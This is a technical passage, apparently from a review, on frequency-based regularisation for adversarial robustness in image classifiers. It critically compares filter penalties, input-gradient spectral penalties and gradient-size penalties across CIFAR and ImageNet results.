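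With the penalty, signal decomposition gave a ResNet-20 two to three points more robust accuracy than weight decomposition. The two decompositions compute the same function of the same coefficients, so in exact arithmetic their gradients would be identical too. Lukasik and colleagues suspect that limited numerical precision causes the difference.

### The penalty, worked out for four filters

For a layer of 3×3 filters, the most plausible reading of the penalty is

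$$R(C) = 2\,\|C_{\text{high}}\|_2 + \max\big(\|C_{\text{mid}}\|_2 - \|C_{0,0}\|_2,\; 0\big).$$

Here $C_{\text{high}}$ contains the five coefficients with $i = 2$ or $j = 2$, $C_{\text{mid}}$ contains $C_{0,1}$, $C_{1,0}$ and $C_{1,1}$, and each norm runs over all the filters in the layer. The high-frequency term shrinks the fastest patterns. The ordering term applies only when the middle coefficients outweigh the flat one. Training minimises

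$$L + \lambda \sum_{\text{layers}} R(C),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and the sum normally covers the first third of the network.

The published equation is ambiguous, so this reading needs justification. The equation gives the high indices of a $k \times k$ filter as $\lceil k/2\rceil$ to $k$, although the indices stop at $k-1$, and it could mean only the coefficients whose indices are both high. For a 3×3 filter, that would leave only the chequered pattern. But Lukasik and colleagues contrast their penalty with a variant that spares purely horizontal and vertical patterns, so theirs must include patterns with one high index. The equation also multiplies the high-frequency term by an index, whereas the text mentions $k/2$. The factor of 2 used here comes from their formula for the reversed penalty on 3×3 filters. Read literally, the equation would also put $C_{0,0}$ in the middle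 group, and the ordering term could then be zero only if the other three coefficients were zero. For anyone reimplementing the method, the published code is a better source for these details than the equation.

The table applies the penalty to four filters, each treated as the only filter in its layer. In all of them the absolute weights sum to 1. The smoothing filter is $[1,2,1]/4$ in both directions. The edge filter is the classic Sobel filter, which smooths down the columns and measures the slope along the rows:

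$$\frac18\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 2 & 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0 & -1\end{pmatrix} = V_{0,1} - \tfrac13 V_{2,1}.$$

| Filter | High-frequency term | Ordering term | Penalty | Share of one-pixel stripes that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Smoothing | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0% |
| Edge | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0% |
| Copy of one pixel | 5.18 | 0 | 5.18 | 100% |

The penalty is larger for the edge filter than for the smoothing filter, as intended. This order also holds on the narrower reading of the equation, where the penalties would be 1 for the edge filter and 0.22 for the smoothing filter. But the averaging filter has no penalty, although it lets some of the finest stripes through, while the smoothing filter is penalised even though it removes them completely.

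The last row is a problem for the idea of imitating adversarial training, because the penalty may discourage the first-layer filters that adversarial training encourages. Lukasik and colleagues themselves say that networks trained against per-pixel attacks mostly learn threshold filters in that layer. The simplest threshold filter copies a single pixel, and the bias and ReLU after it cut off small values. This filter has by far the largest penalty in the table.

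Pooling the norms over a layer also weakens the ordering term. If a layer contains one smoothing filter and one edge filter, the flat coefficient of the smoothing filter offsets the middle coefficient of the edge filter, so the ordering term is zero. The layer's penalty is then 1.18, which is lower than the penalty for the edge filter alone.

Even if training drove every high coefficient to zero, filters could still combine $p_0$ and $p_1$ in each direction. The response of $p_1$ is $|\sin\omega|$, which reaches its maximum of 1 for a wave four pixels long, so the network could still respond fully to quite fine detail.

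### Results on small images

Lukasik and colleagues trained each network five times and averaged the results. The table gives their figures for CIFAR-10, with attacks at 1/255 and the penalty applied through signal decomposition.

| Network | Penalty | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | No | 91.29% | 30.92% | 10.78% | 67.96% |
| ResNet-20 | Yes | 90.54% | 44.42% | 29.14% | 74.14% |
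| ResNet-9 | No | 94.29% | 53.04% | 37.49% | 73.38% |
| ResNet-9 | Yes | 93.09% | 56.89% | 44.80% | 77.72% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | No | 90.38% | 54.05% | 45.51% | 68.09% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Yes | 89.18% | 59.68% | 53.50% | 71.87% |

For ResNet-20, the penalty nearly triples AutoAttack accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point. The standard deviation across runs is about one point, so the gain is too large to be noise. Lukasik and colleagues report the best of several settings, which usually makes a method look better than it is, but even their worst setting reached 25.0%.

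The AutoAttack column is more trustworthy than the PGD column. On EfficientNet-B0, 40-step PGD left accuracy slightly higher than single-step FGSM did, with or without the penalty. An iterated attack should be stronger, so the PGD attack was probably too weak.

The gain is also small compared with the differences between architectures. An EfficientNet-B0 with no penalty is far more robust than a ResNet-20 with one. The penalised ResNet-20 still misclassifies 71% of the test images under AutoAttack, even with a perturbation budget of a single brightness step (1/255), an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Except on MNIST, the paper does not test networks trained without adversarial examples at larger budgets than this.

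ResNet-20 was less robust with other methods that suppress high frequencies than with the penalty. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 8.5% with FrequencyLowCut pooling, between 13.8% and 18.2% with three other kinds of smoothed downsampling, and 11.4% when noise was added to patches of the training images. Lukasik and colleagues say that combining their penalty with another method often gives the best robustness, but their AutoAttack figures offer little support for this. Adding FrequencyLowCut pooling to the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.8% to 46.1% for ResNet-9 but lowered it from 53.5% to 50.3% for EfficientNet-B0.

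Results on the other small-image datasets vary. This table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255, or 16/255 for MNIST, again with signal decomposition.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary | Decomposed, no penalty | Penalised | Unaltered images, ordinary → penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 1.17% | 1.13% | 5.11% | 60.41% → 58.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-9 | 10.13% | 11.48% | 18.26% | 75.80% → 75.27% |
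| CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B0 | 18.76% | 13.21% | 25.42% | 62.09% → 60.49% |
| SVHN | ResNet-20 | 69.81% | 71.74% | 73.03% | 96.31% → 96.34% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-9 | 9.57% | 9.15% | 10.39% | 53.20% → 51.22% |
| MNIST | ResNet-20 | 8.92% | 16.80% | 21.71% | 99.68% → 99.69% |

The MNIST figures have standard deviations of 8 to 12 points, so they provide almost no evidence. On SVHN the gain is small, and more than half of it comes from the decomposition. On TinyImageNet the penalty lowers ordinary accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy by less than one. Lukasik and colleagues point out that SVHN and TinyImageNet are the two datasets where perturbations are more low-frequency than high-frequency. The penalty helps most where the weakness lies largely in fine detail, which supports their explanation of how it works but also limits its use.

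The results on corrupted images fit the same explanation. At the highest severity, the penalty raised the accuracy of ResNet-20 from 38% to 80% on pixelated images and from 35% to 58% on images with Gaussian blur. Pixelation and blur destroy fine detail, so they do less harm to a network that relies less on it. Accuracy also rose from 51% to 70% on images with frost, but fell from 32% to 25% on images with impulse noise and from 26% to 22% on images with reduced contrast.

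### Which parts of the penalty matter

The most informative control is the reversed penalty, which shrinks the flat coefficient and discourages the network from letting low frequencies outweigh high ones. It lowered AutoAttack accuracy, as described above, and also cut PGD accuracy for a weight-decomposed ResNet-20 from 30.4% to between 18.7% and 23.9%, depending on the penalty's strength. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. So, at least on CIFAR-10, the original penalty's benefit depends on which frequencies it penalises, not merely on adding restraint to the weights.

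Depth matters less than one might expect. The next table is for a weight-decomposed ResNet-20 with $\lambda = 0.05$.

| Penalised part | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.04% | 10.72% |
| First eighth (three layers) | 90.42% | 22.82% |
| First quarter | 90.13% | 26.08% |
| First third | 89.86% | 26.79% |
| First half | 88.99% | 26.21% |
| Whole network | 88.84% | 26.19% |

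Penalising three layers gives three quarters of the gain. Extending the penalty beyond the first third of the layers only lowers ordinary accuracy. This agrees with the observation that adversarial training mainly shifts the spectra of early layers, but not with the idea that smoothing accumulates steadily with depth.

The strength $\lambda$ hardly matters either. Penalising the first third of this network with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 gave 25.9%, 26.8% and 26.3%. This is probably because the norm in the high-frequency term is not squared. Its pull on the coefficients stays constant as they shrink, whereas that of weight decay weakens, so even the smallest $\lambda$ may reduce the high coefficients to almost nothing. If so, these results are close to the best this penalty can achieve, and a larger $\lambda$ will not help.

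The ordering term adds little, and nearly all the benefit comes from shrinking the high coefficients. Removing the term changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than one point with weight decomposition and lowered it by 0.5 to 2.5 points with signal decomposition. Lukasik and colleagues also tried a penalty that consists only of ordering constraints, requiring each band of coefficients to be smaller than the one below it. On EfficientNet-B0, PGD accuracy was 50.2% with this penalty, 50.0% with no penalty and 58.4% with the standard version.

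Penalising only the diagonal patterns, and not the purely horizontal or vertical ones, gave 24% to 25% accuracy under AutoAttack with weight decomposition. This is just below the accuracy with the full penalty, even though the network can still detect the finest horizontal and vertical stripes. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness depends on removing every high frequency.

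### Can the network undo the penalty?

A network has an easy way to reduce this penalty without changing what it computes. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its own standard deviation, so for any positive number $a$,

$$\mathrm{BN}\big((aW) * x\big) = \mathrm{BN}(W * x)$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty, on the other hand, scales with the weights: $R(aC) = a\,R(C)$. If a layer divides all its weights by ten, its penalty falls to a tenth and its output stays the same. An edge filter shrunk in this way costs 0.17, much less than a full-size smoothing filter.

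The networks evidently did not just shrink all their coefficients uniformly. That would have reduced the reversed penalty equally well, so the two penalties would have had the same effect, but their effects were opposite. The gradient of the high-frequency term acts only on the high coefficients, so it shrinks them relative to the others. Something else would have to shrink the other coefficients for the change to be uniform. Still, because uniform shrinking lowers $R$, its value is a poor guide to how smooth a layer is. A penalty on the ratio $\|C_{\text{high}}\|/\|C\|$ would fix this, since uniform shrinking leaves the ratio unchanged.

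Later layers are a more serious concern, since they can amplify whatever the smooth filters let through. In a ResNet, the skip connections offer another route, because the input they add has not been filtered. If the block outputs the negative of an averaged copy, then in a single row the sum is

$$[0,1,0] - \tfrac13[1,1,1] = \tfrac13[-1,2,-1],$$

which is the comparing filter at four thirds of its strength. The averaging filter incurs no penalty, yet together with the skip connection it has rebuilt a detector of fine detail. Real blocks contain two convolutions with a ReLU between them, so the sum is not quite so tidy, but the principle is the same.

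Lukasik and colleagues measured the spectra of the feature maps, the channels each layer outputs, on a batch of unaltered images. In a ResNet-20, the penalty covers the seven convolutions before the first downsampling step. The feature maps of these layers shifted towards low frequencies, but the shift was relatively small and weaker than with adversarial training. In the deeper, unpenalised layers, the feature maps shifted slightly towards high frequencies compared with those of an ordinary network.

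That last result is what one would expect if the later layers partly compensated, but it does not prove that they restored any vulnerability. The spectrum of a feature map describes how the network represents a normal image, and a layer can contain fine detail that the class scores don't depend on. The depth experiment also suggests that compensation by later 3×3 filters is not the main limit. Penalising the whole network should have suppressed that compensation and raised robust accuracy, but robust accuracy did not rise. It is still unclear what the network can do through skip connections, channel mixing and the unpenalised slope pattern. FGSM perturbations against the penalised networks did move to lower frequencies, so the penalty affected more than the filters themselves.

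### Larger photographs

On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues trained each network once. They give no AutoAttack results because, without adversarial training, accuracy under that attack was 0% even at a perturbation size of 1/255. The penalty therefore provides no real adversarial robustness at ImageNet scale. PGD, a weaker attack, still allows some comparison between the networks.

| Network | Version | Unaltered images | PGD, 1/255 | Corruption error (lower is better) | Shape score |
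|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | Ordinary | 75.44% | 2.32% | 54.54 | 23.52% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Penalised, weight decomposition | 75.44% | 4.43% | 52.03 | 29.38% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Penalised, signal decomposition | 74.42% | 5.33% | 51.12 | 25.78% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Ordinary | 81.32% | 3.93% | 41.92 | 24.84% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Penalised, weight decomposition | 79.25% | 4.22% | 44.31 | 32.27% |

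ConvNeXt-Tiny lost two points of ordinary accuracy and handled corruptions worse, while it gained 0.3 points of accuracy under a weak attack. From a single run, that gain is indistinguishable from zero. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt's larger filters, 7×7 instead of 3×3 or 5×5, need different settings.

The formula suggests a more specific explanation. For a 7×7 filter, the high-frequency term starts at index 4 and the ordering term covers only indices 0 and 1. Neither term penalises the 12 of 49 coefficients whose larger index is 2 or 3. These coefficients correspond to patterns with waves between about five and seven pixels long, so a ConvNeXt can shift its sensitivity to those patterns without increasing the penalty. A 3×3 filter has no such gap. Extending the high-frequency term to lower indices would be an easy way to test this explanation, but Lukasik and colleagues did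 not try it. The explanation is also incomplete, since EfficientNet-B0 has many 3×3 filters and gained only two or three points.

The shape score in the last column, which rose for both networks, is measured on images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ConvNeXt-Tiny also became better at recognising silhouettes (from 62.5% to 65.6%) and much worse at recognising line drawings of edges (from 48.1% to 38.8%). These results are good evidence that the penalty changes which image features a network uses, but weaker evidence that it makes the network robust. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024), a later paper by two of the same researchers, compared 48 versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. It found that neither a preference for shape nor one for particular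 frequencies was enough to predict how well a model would generalise overall.

### Combining the penalty with adversarial training

Lukasik and colleagues expected native robustness to complement adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 they trained against single-step FGSM attacks at 8/255 and then ran AutoAttack.

| Network | AutoAttack, ordinary → penalised | Unaltered images, ordinary → penalised |
|---|---|---|
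| ResNet-20 | 36.09% → 36.47% | 73.73% → 73.01% |
| ResNet-9 | 0.00% → 40.14% | 81.70% → 82.56% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 34.04% → 36.76% | 63.00% → 68.89% |

ResNet-9 improved greatly because the penalty stopped its training from collapsing. The ordinary ResNet-9 suffered the same collapse that FrequencyLowCut pooling prevents. ResNet-20 did not collapse, and the penalty made no real difference to it. With weight decomposition, the penalty slightly reduced ResNet-20's robust accuracy, to 35.6%.

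Adversarial training also removed the penalty's advantage on common corruptions. The penalised ResNet-20 fell from 74.1% to 66.7%, about the same as the ordinary network after adversarial training.

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against single-step PGD at 4/255. The weight-decomposed version with the penalty reached 24.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.3% for the ordinary network, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 56.9% to 58.1%. Four penalty strengths gave between 23.3% and 24.3% under AutoAttack, so the small gain is probably real even though each figure comes from one run. Signal decomposition showed no such gain (22.3%), and penalising the whole network reduced robust accuracy to 19.9%.

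### Later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the penalty. The closest successor, *First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2025), has the same goal but uses a different method. It replaces only the first layer of a CNN and trains the network on unaltered images. For ResNet-20, the new layer has 256 filters of 15×15 weights instead of 16 filters of 3×3. The layer also takes the maximum over each 5×5 neighbourhood, keeping an output at every position.

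A 15×15 filter can be far more selective about frequency than a 3×3 one, and Suresh and colleagues report that the layer weakens high frequencies even though the training loss does not penalise them. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, their ResNet-20 reached 55.1% under AutoAttack, against 29.1% for Lukasik and colleagues, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.1%, compared with 90.5%. EfficientNet-B0 had a better trade-off, with 62.3% against 53.5% under AutoAttack and 87.1% against 89.2% on unaltered images. A larger network on CIFAR-100 lost almost 16 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

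The new layer also has sixteen times as many channels and a new nonlinear step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filter frequencies. It does show that changing a single layer can provide more robustness at this budget than penalising a third of the network. This fits the finding that the penalty's largest gains come from its first three layers.

Suresh and colleagues' further claim that their CIFAR-10 network outperforms adversarial training does not hold up. They take the figures for adversarial training from Lukasik and colleagues, who trained against attacks at 8/255. The 49.9% they quote for FGSM is an accuracy on training images at that budget, and the 36.5% for AutoAttack is almost certainly for 8/255 as well, but their own results are for 1/255. The same problem probably affects their ImageNet comparison, in which an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with the new layer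 scores 53.0% under AutoAttack, against 24.3% for the penalty. The 24.3% is for 4/255, while Suresh and colleagues use 1/255 by default and give no other budget for this test. They agree with Lukasik and colleagues about native robustness on ImageNet, which the new layer does not provide without adversarial training.

Other recent work does not constrain the weights directly. Grabinski, in a 2025 doctoral thesis, pursues native robustness through alias-free pooling. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) penalises the outputs of early layers. Each input passes through the layer twice, once unchanged and once after a Gaussian low-pass filter, and an extra loss term encourages the two sets of activations to match. Lukasik and colleagues had argued against acting on feature maps because the effect then depends on which frequencies the training images contain. But a loss on activations, unlike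 a loss on weights, measures how fine detail affects the layer's output, however the filters and channels combine to produce it.

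## Penalising the model's sensitivity instead of its filters

A filter penalty depends only on the weights, so it doesn't account for what skip connections, channel mixing and later layers do with the filters' outputs. The alternative is to penalise how sensitive the whole model is to changes in the image.

### The spectrum of the input gradient

The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a small change $\delta$,

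$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \langle \nabla_x L, \delta\rangle.$$

If $\delta = tv$, a small multiple of a wave $v$, the loss changes by about $t\,\langle\nabla_x L, v\rangle$. The Fourier transform computes this inner product for each wave, so each Fourier coefficient of the gradient is the model's sensitivity to one wave.

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to a row of four pixels is $(3,-1,3,-1)$. Its dot product with the alternating pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)/2$ is 4, and its dot product with the uniform pattern $(1,1,1,1)/2$ is 2. A small alternating perturbation therefore raises the loss twice as fast as a uniform one of the same Euclidean length.

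The general proof, by Krishnamachari and colleagues, uses only the chain rule. It holds for any transform that preserves lengths, including a suitably scaled cosine transform, and for any differentiable model, with or without convolutions.

To measure a model's Fourier sensitivity, they average the gradient over the three colour channels, take its Fourier transform $G$, and add up the power in rings around frequency zero. The share of ring $k$ is

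$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |G(u,v)|^2},$$

where $r(u,v)$ is the distance from frequency zero, rounded to a whole number. They then average the shares over many images.

This measure misses two kinds of sensitivity. It leaves out frequency zero, so the four-pixel model above would count as entirely high-frequency even though it reacts to uniform shifts. It also misses some fine detail because it averages the colours before the transform. If a model responds to red stripes that alternate with blue ones, the gradients in the two channels can have opposite signs and cancel, but an attacker can still use such colour patterns.

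The choice of formula may also affect comparisons between architectures. Krishnamachari and colleagues found a vision transformer sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while several CNNs became less sensitive at higher frequencies. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports a high-frequency share of only 0.37 for a ViT-B/16, against 0.55 for a ResNet-50. It averages the logarithm of the gradient's spectrum within each ring instead of summing the power, so the large outer rings carry less weight.

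### Penalising the high-frequency share

Training can use the same shares as a penalty. The version that favours low frequencies minimises

$$L + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k,$$

where $N$ is the image height, so it penalises everything above ring 5 on CIFAR-10 and above ring 37 on ImageNet. Other versions favour middle frequencies, high frequencies, or an even spread across rings. Krishnamachari and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, the smallest value that gave the intended spectrum on held-out images. Doubling it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.1% to 84.6% without changing the spectrum any further.

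They trained several CNNs this way, including ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, but no transformers. The table shows accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 on 25 classes of ImageNet, with moderately severe corruptions. The low-frequency network used $\lambda = 1$ and the even-spread network used $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Test images | No penalty | Low frequencies favoured | Even spread favoured | Adversarial training |
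|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.6 | 83.8 | 88.5 | 81.8 |
| Defocus blur | 59.2 | 71.5 | 65.8 | 58.4 |
| Motion blur | 71.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 67.0 |
| Snow | 46.8 | 54.2 | 58.2 | 50.3 |
| Fog | 44.6 | 46.7 | 59.7 | 13.7 |
| Reduced contrast | 40.9 | 46.6 | 53.0 | 18.5 |
| JPEG compression | 74.1 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

Favouring low frequencies helped most against blur, which destroys fine detail, while an even spread was better for weather and contrast. But frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because the version that favours high frequencies also improved accuracy on fog (51.1%), reduced contrast (49.8%) and unaltered images (87.3%). Penalising the input gradient may simply help when there are few training images. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models* (2017) reports that gradient penalties raise accuracy on relatively small datasets. Drucker and LeCun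 proposed penalising the gradient's squared length in 1991, under the name double backpropagation.

When Krishnamachari and colleagues removed everything above ring 5 from the CIFAR-10 test images, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 18.6%, while that of a ResNet-50 trained with the low-frequency penalty fell only from 87.1% to 78.3%. This test favours the penalty because both use the same cutoff. Training on low-pass filtered images gave almost the same accuracy on unaltered images (86.6%) as the penalty did, so a much simpler method might achieve a similar result. On CIFAR-100, the penalty cut accuracy on unaltered images from 76.2% to 62.5%.

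They also added single waves of Euclidean length 4 to CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy averaged over all waves was 31.5% without a penalty, 47.5% with low frequencies favoured and 54.3% with middle frequencies favoured. Pushing sensitivity as low as possible therefore did not give the best protection, even against blind, single-wave noise.

When the penalty made networks favour middle frequencies, PGD perturbations against those networks also had most of their energy in middle frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues do not report the networks' accuracy under these attacks, so the experiment shows that the perturbations shifted in frequency but not that they became harder to find.

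### What happens under attack

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, did measure accuracy under attack, using a similar penalty. For each row and column of the gradient's spectrum, they multiply together powers of the magnitudes $M_i$,

$$\prod_i M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

with exponents that fall evenly from 1 at the lowest frequency to $-1$ at the highest. With three frequencies, this is just $M_1/M_3$. They add up the products and reward a large total. The exponents sum to zero, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant changes nothing. Like the shares, this penalty controls the shape of the gradient's spectrum but not the gradient's size.

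On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the low-frequency score of a ResNet-18's gradient from 1.56 to 16.71, compared with 7.49 for a network adversarially trained with PGD. It did not improve robust accuracy, which was 0% with and without the penalty under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

The high-frequency share of a gradient's power can fall without making the model less vulnerable. If the high frequencies have power 60 and the low ones 40, the high-frequency share is 60%. Raising the low-frequency power to 1,140 reduces the share to 5%, but the model is as sensitive to fine detail as before and far more sensitive to broad shading. Chan and colleagues conclude that strong adversarial examples are more than high-frequency noise. However, their adversarially trained networks used a budget of 8/255, at which an ordinary CNN has almost no accuracy left. Penalising the share might still help at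 1/255, where the cosine-coefficient penalty did.

The penalty did help with common corruptions, raising accuracy under Gaussian noise from 48.7% to 54.3%, although accuracy on images with reduced contrast fell from 75.1% to 73.5%. Adding it to FGSM training raised PGD accuracy from 0.01% to 46.3%, close to the 49.6% from full PGD training, and Chan and colleagues report that this gain holds under AutoAttack. But the gain comes from preventing the collapse of FGSM training, which alias-free pooling and the cosine-coefficient penalty also prevent, and GradAlign, which does not target frequencies, did just as well (47.0%). On SVHN the penalty prevented the collapse only some of the time, with an average of 19.6% and a standard deviation of 16 points.

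*Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports a more optimistic result. Its method, Fourier Gradient Regularization, penalises the high-frequency components of the input gradient. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method could more than double robust accuracy under PGD with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The abstract mentions no stronger attack, and it doesn't give the perturbation budget or the robust accuracy before the improvement, which could be anything from 2% to 40%. A small budget would reconcile this result with the zeros that Chan and colleagues found. So would a loss that penalises the amount of high-frequency power rather than its share, because such a loss can't improve just because the low frequencies grow.

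### Penalising the gradient's size

Penalising the gradient at every frequency works much better, at least in some networks. Under a per-pixel budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker's best move against a linear function is to shift every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. This raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The loss

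$$L + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

is therefore a linear approximation to the inner maximum of adversarial training, but computing it requires only unaltered images.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used a weighted version of this loss to train a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that restricts self-attention to local windows. They started from a pretrained model, trained it on ImageNet and tested it with AutoAttack.

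| Training | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient-size penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

This is native robustness, since the training includes no perturbed images, and it comes within five points of adversarial training at the standard ImageNet budget. The cosine-coefficient penalty left ImageNet networks with 0% accuracy at a quarter of that budget. Different architectures account for some of the difference, but these figures suggest that high frequencies are not the main thing to penalise.

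The choice of nonlinear function was critical. With ReLU, a ResNet-50 trained with the gradient-size penalty had 6.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, and its ordinary accuracy fell to 16.9%. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, robust accuracy was 30.0%, close to the 32.6% from adversarial training. A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so gradient descent on a penalty that contains this gradient may not work. However, a gradient penalty can still have an effect with ReLU, since Krishnamachari and colleagues used one to shift the spectrum of an ordinary ResNet-50.

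Another experiment complicates the conclusion that only the gradient's size matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer to align the gradients of its class scores with a map of the image's edges, using a loss that ignores the gradients' size. The model reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. This suggests that the gradient's direction can matter too, though its size may have fallen as a side effect. Because an edge map is full of thin lines, the loss did not really penalise fine detail.

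### Why a small gradient is not enough

The exact effect of a perturbation depends on the gradient along the whole path from the original image to the perturbed one:

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) = \int_0^1 \langle \nabla_x L(x+t\delta),\, \delta\rangle\, dt.$$

A gradient penalty acts only at the start of the path, $t=0$. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the loss can rise by at most

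$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The penalty shrinks the first term but does not constrain $\beta$, and the second term dominates as the budget grows. The same limitation applies within each frequency band, since a gradient with no fine detail at $x$ may have plenty at a nearby point.

Even in a linear classifier, the loss gradient can shrink without any gain in robustness. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a score of $m = \langle w, x\rangle$ and has the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The input gradient then has length $\|w\|_2/(1+e^m)$, which is $0.27\,\|w\|_2$ at $m=1$. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the score to 10 and shrinks the gradient about 600-fold, to $0.00045\,\|w\|_2$. But the decision boundary does not move, so the attacker needs the same perturbation as before.

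Something similar happens in real networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran ten-step PGD against an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, and the attack failed on 0.25% of them. The gradient's average size on those images was 0.03, compared with 11.8 on the images where an adversarially trained ResNet-50 withstood the attack. Yet AutoAttack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. The tiny gradients had stopped PGD without making the network robust, a problem called gradient masking.

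The Swin transformer's robustness is better supported, because it persisted under AutoAttack and fell towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. The evidence is still experimental, and the penalty does not guarantee robustness.

### Weight penalties and gradient penalties compared

Unlike a filter penalty, a gradient penalty depends on the training images and their labels. It can therefore target the frequencies a model uses on a given dataset, but it doesn't directly control the model's behaviour on very different images. The effect does seem to carry over to unseen images from the same dataset. Krishnamachari and colleagues measured sensitivity on validation images and found that its spectrum varied little between images.

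Gradient penalties slow training much more than the faster form of the cosine-coefficient penalty, which added less than 1% to the time of a training step. They require differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels, then differentiating the result with respect to the weights. For the Swin transformer, this raised the time per batch from 0.75 to 1.85 seconds, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training. Chan and colleagues measured 0.16 seconds per step for ordinary training, 0.60 with their penalty and 1.34 for PGD training.

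A gradient penalty covers the whole network. If two smoothing filters detect fine detail when their outputs are subtracted, that sensitivity appears in the input gradient, whichever layer does the subtraction. Shrinking the weights before batch normalisation does not reduce the penalty either, because the model's function, and therefore its gradient, stays the same. But the penalty controls only the response to very small changes at the training images. A penalty on cosine coefficients controls even less of the model's behaviour. Applying the spectral norm constraint to every layer would limit the effect of a perturbation on any image, though in deep networks the limit is usually too loose to be useful.

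In a standard vision transformer, a filter penalty can act only on the patch embedding, whereas a gradient penalty can act on the whole model. The smooth activation functions in modern transformers also make training with a gradient penalty easier. Penalising the gradient's size made the Swin transformer robust, but nobody appears to have tested a frequency-selective gradient penalty on a transformer.

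## Why lower sensitivity to high frequencies is not yet robustness

Penalties on filters and on gradients can both make a network less sensitive to fine detail. That makes the network robust only if an attacker cannot do as much damage at other frequencies. PGD follows the model's gradient, so it concentrates on whichever frequencies can still cause errors, without the attacker having to search for them.

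### A classifier with two weak bands

Take a row of $N$ pixels, with $N$ even, and a linear classifier that reacts to only two patterns: a uniform change in brightness and the alternating pattern. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score of the correct class by

$$\frac1N\sum_{n}\big(A + (-1)^n B\big)\,\delta_n,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive numbers that give the sensitivity to uniform and alternating changes. Under a per-pixel budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. Half of the pixels have the coefficient $A+B$ and half have $A-B$, so the largest possible drop is

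$$\varepsilon\,\frac{|A+B| + |A-B|}{2} = \varepsilon\max(A,B).$$

Only the larger sensitivity matters. Suppose the score starts at 12, the classifier fails when the score reaches zero, and $A$ and $B$ are measured in points per brightness step.

| Classifier | $A$ (low) | $B$ (high) | Budget that fools it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly high-frequency weakness | 3 | 6 | 2/255 |
| The same, with the high band closed | 3 | 0 | 4/255 |
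| Mainly low-frequency weakness | 6 | 3 | 2/255 |
| The same, with the high band closed | 6 | 0 | 2/255 |

Removing a network's sensitivity to high frequencies doubles the perturbation size an attacker needs if the network is most vulnerable at those frequencies, but has no effect if it is most vulnerable at low ones. A filter penalty should therefore help more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, where networks are usually more vulnerable at low and middle frequencies.

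Even the improved classifier fails at 4/255, so the defence would appear to work in a test at 3/255 but not at the usual 8/255. Training could also undo some of the gain if the network makes up for the missing detail by relying more on broad shading. If $A$ rises from 3 to 5 as a result, the attacker needs only 2.4/255.

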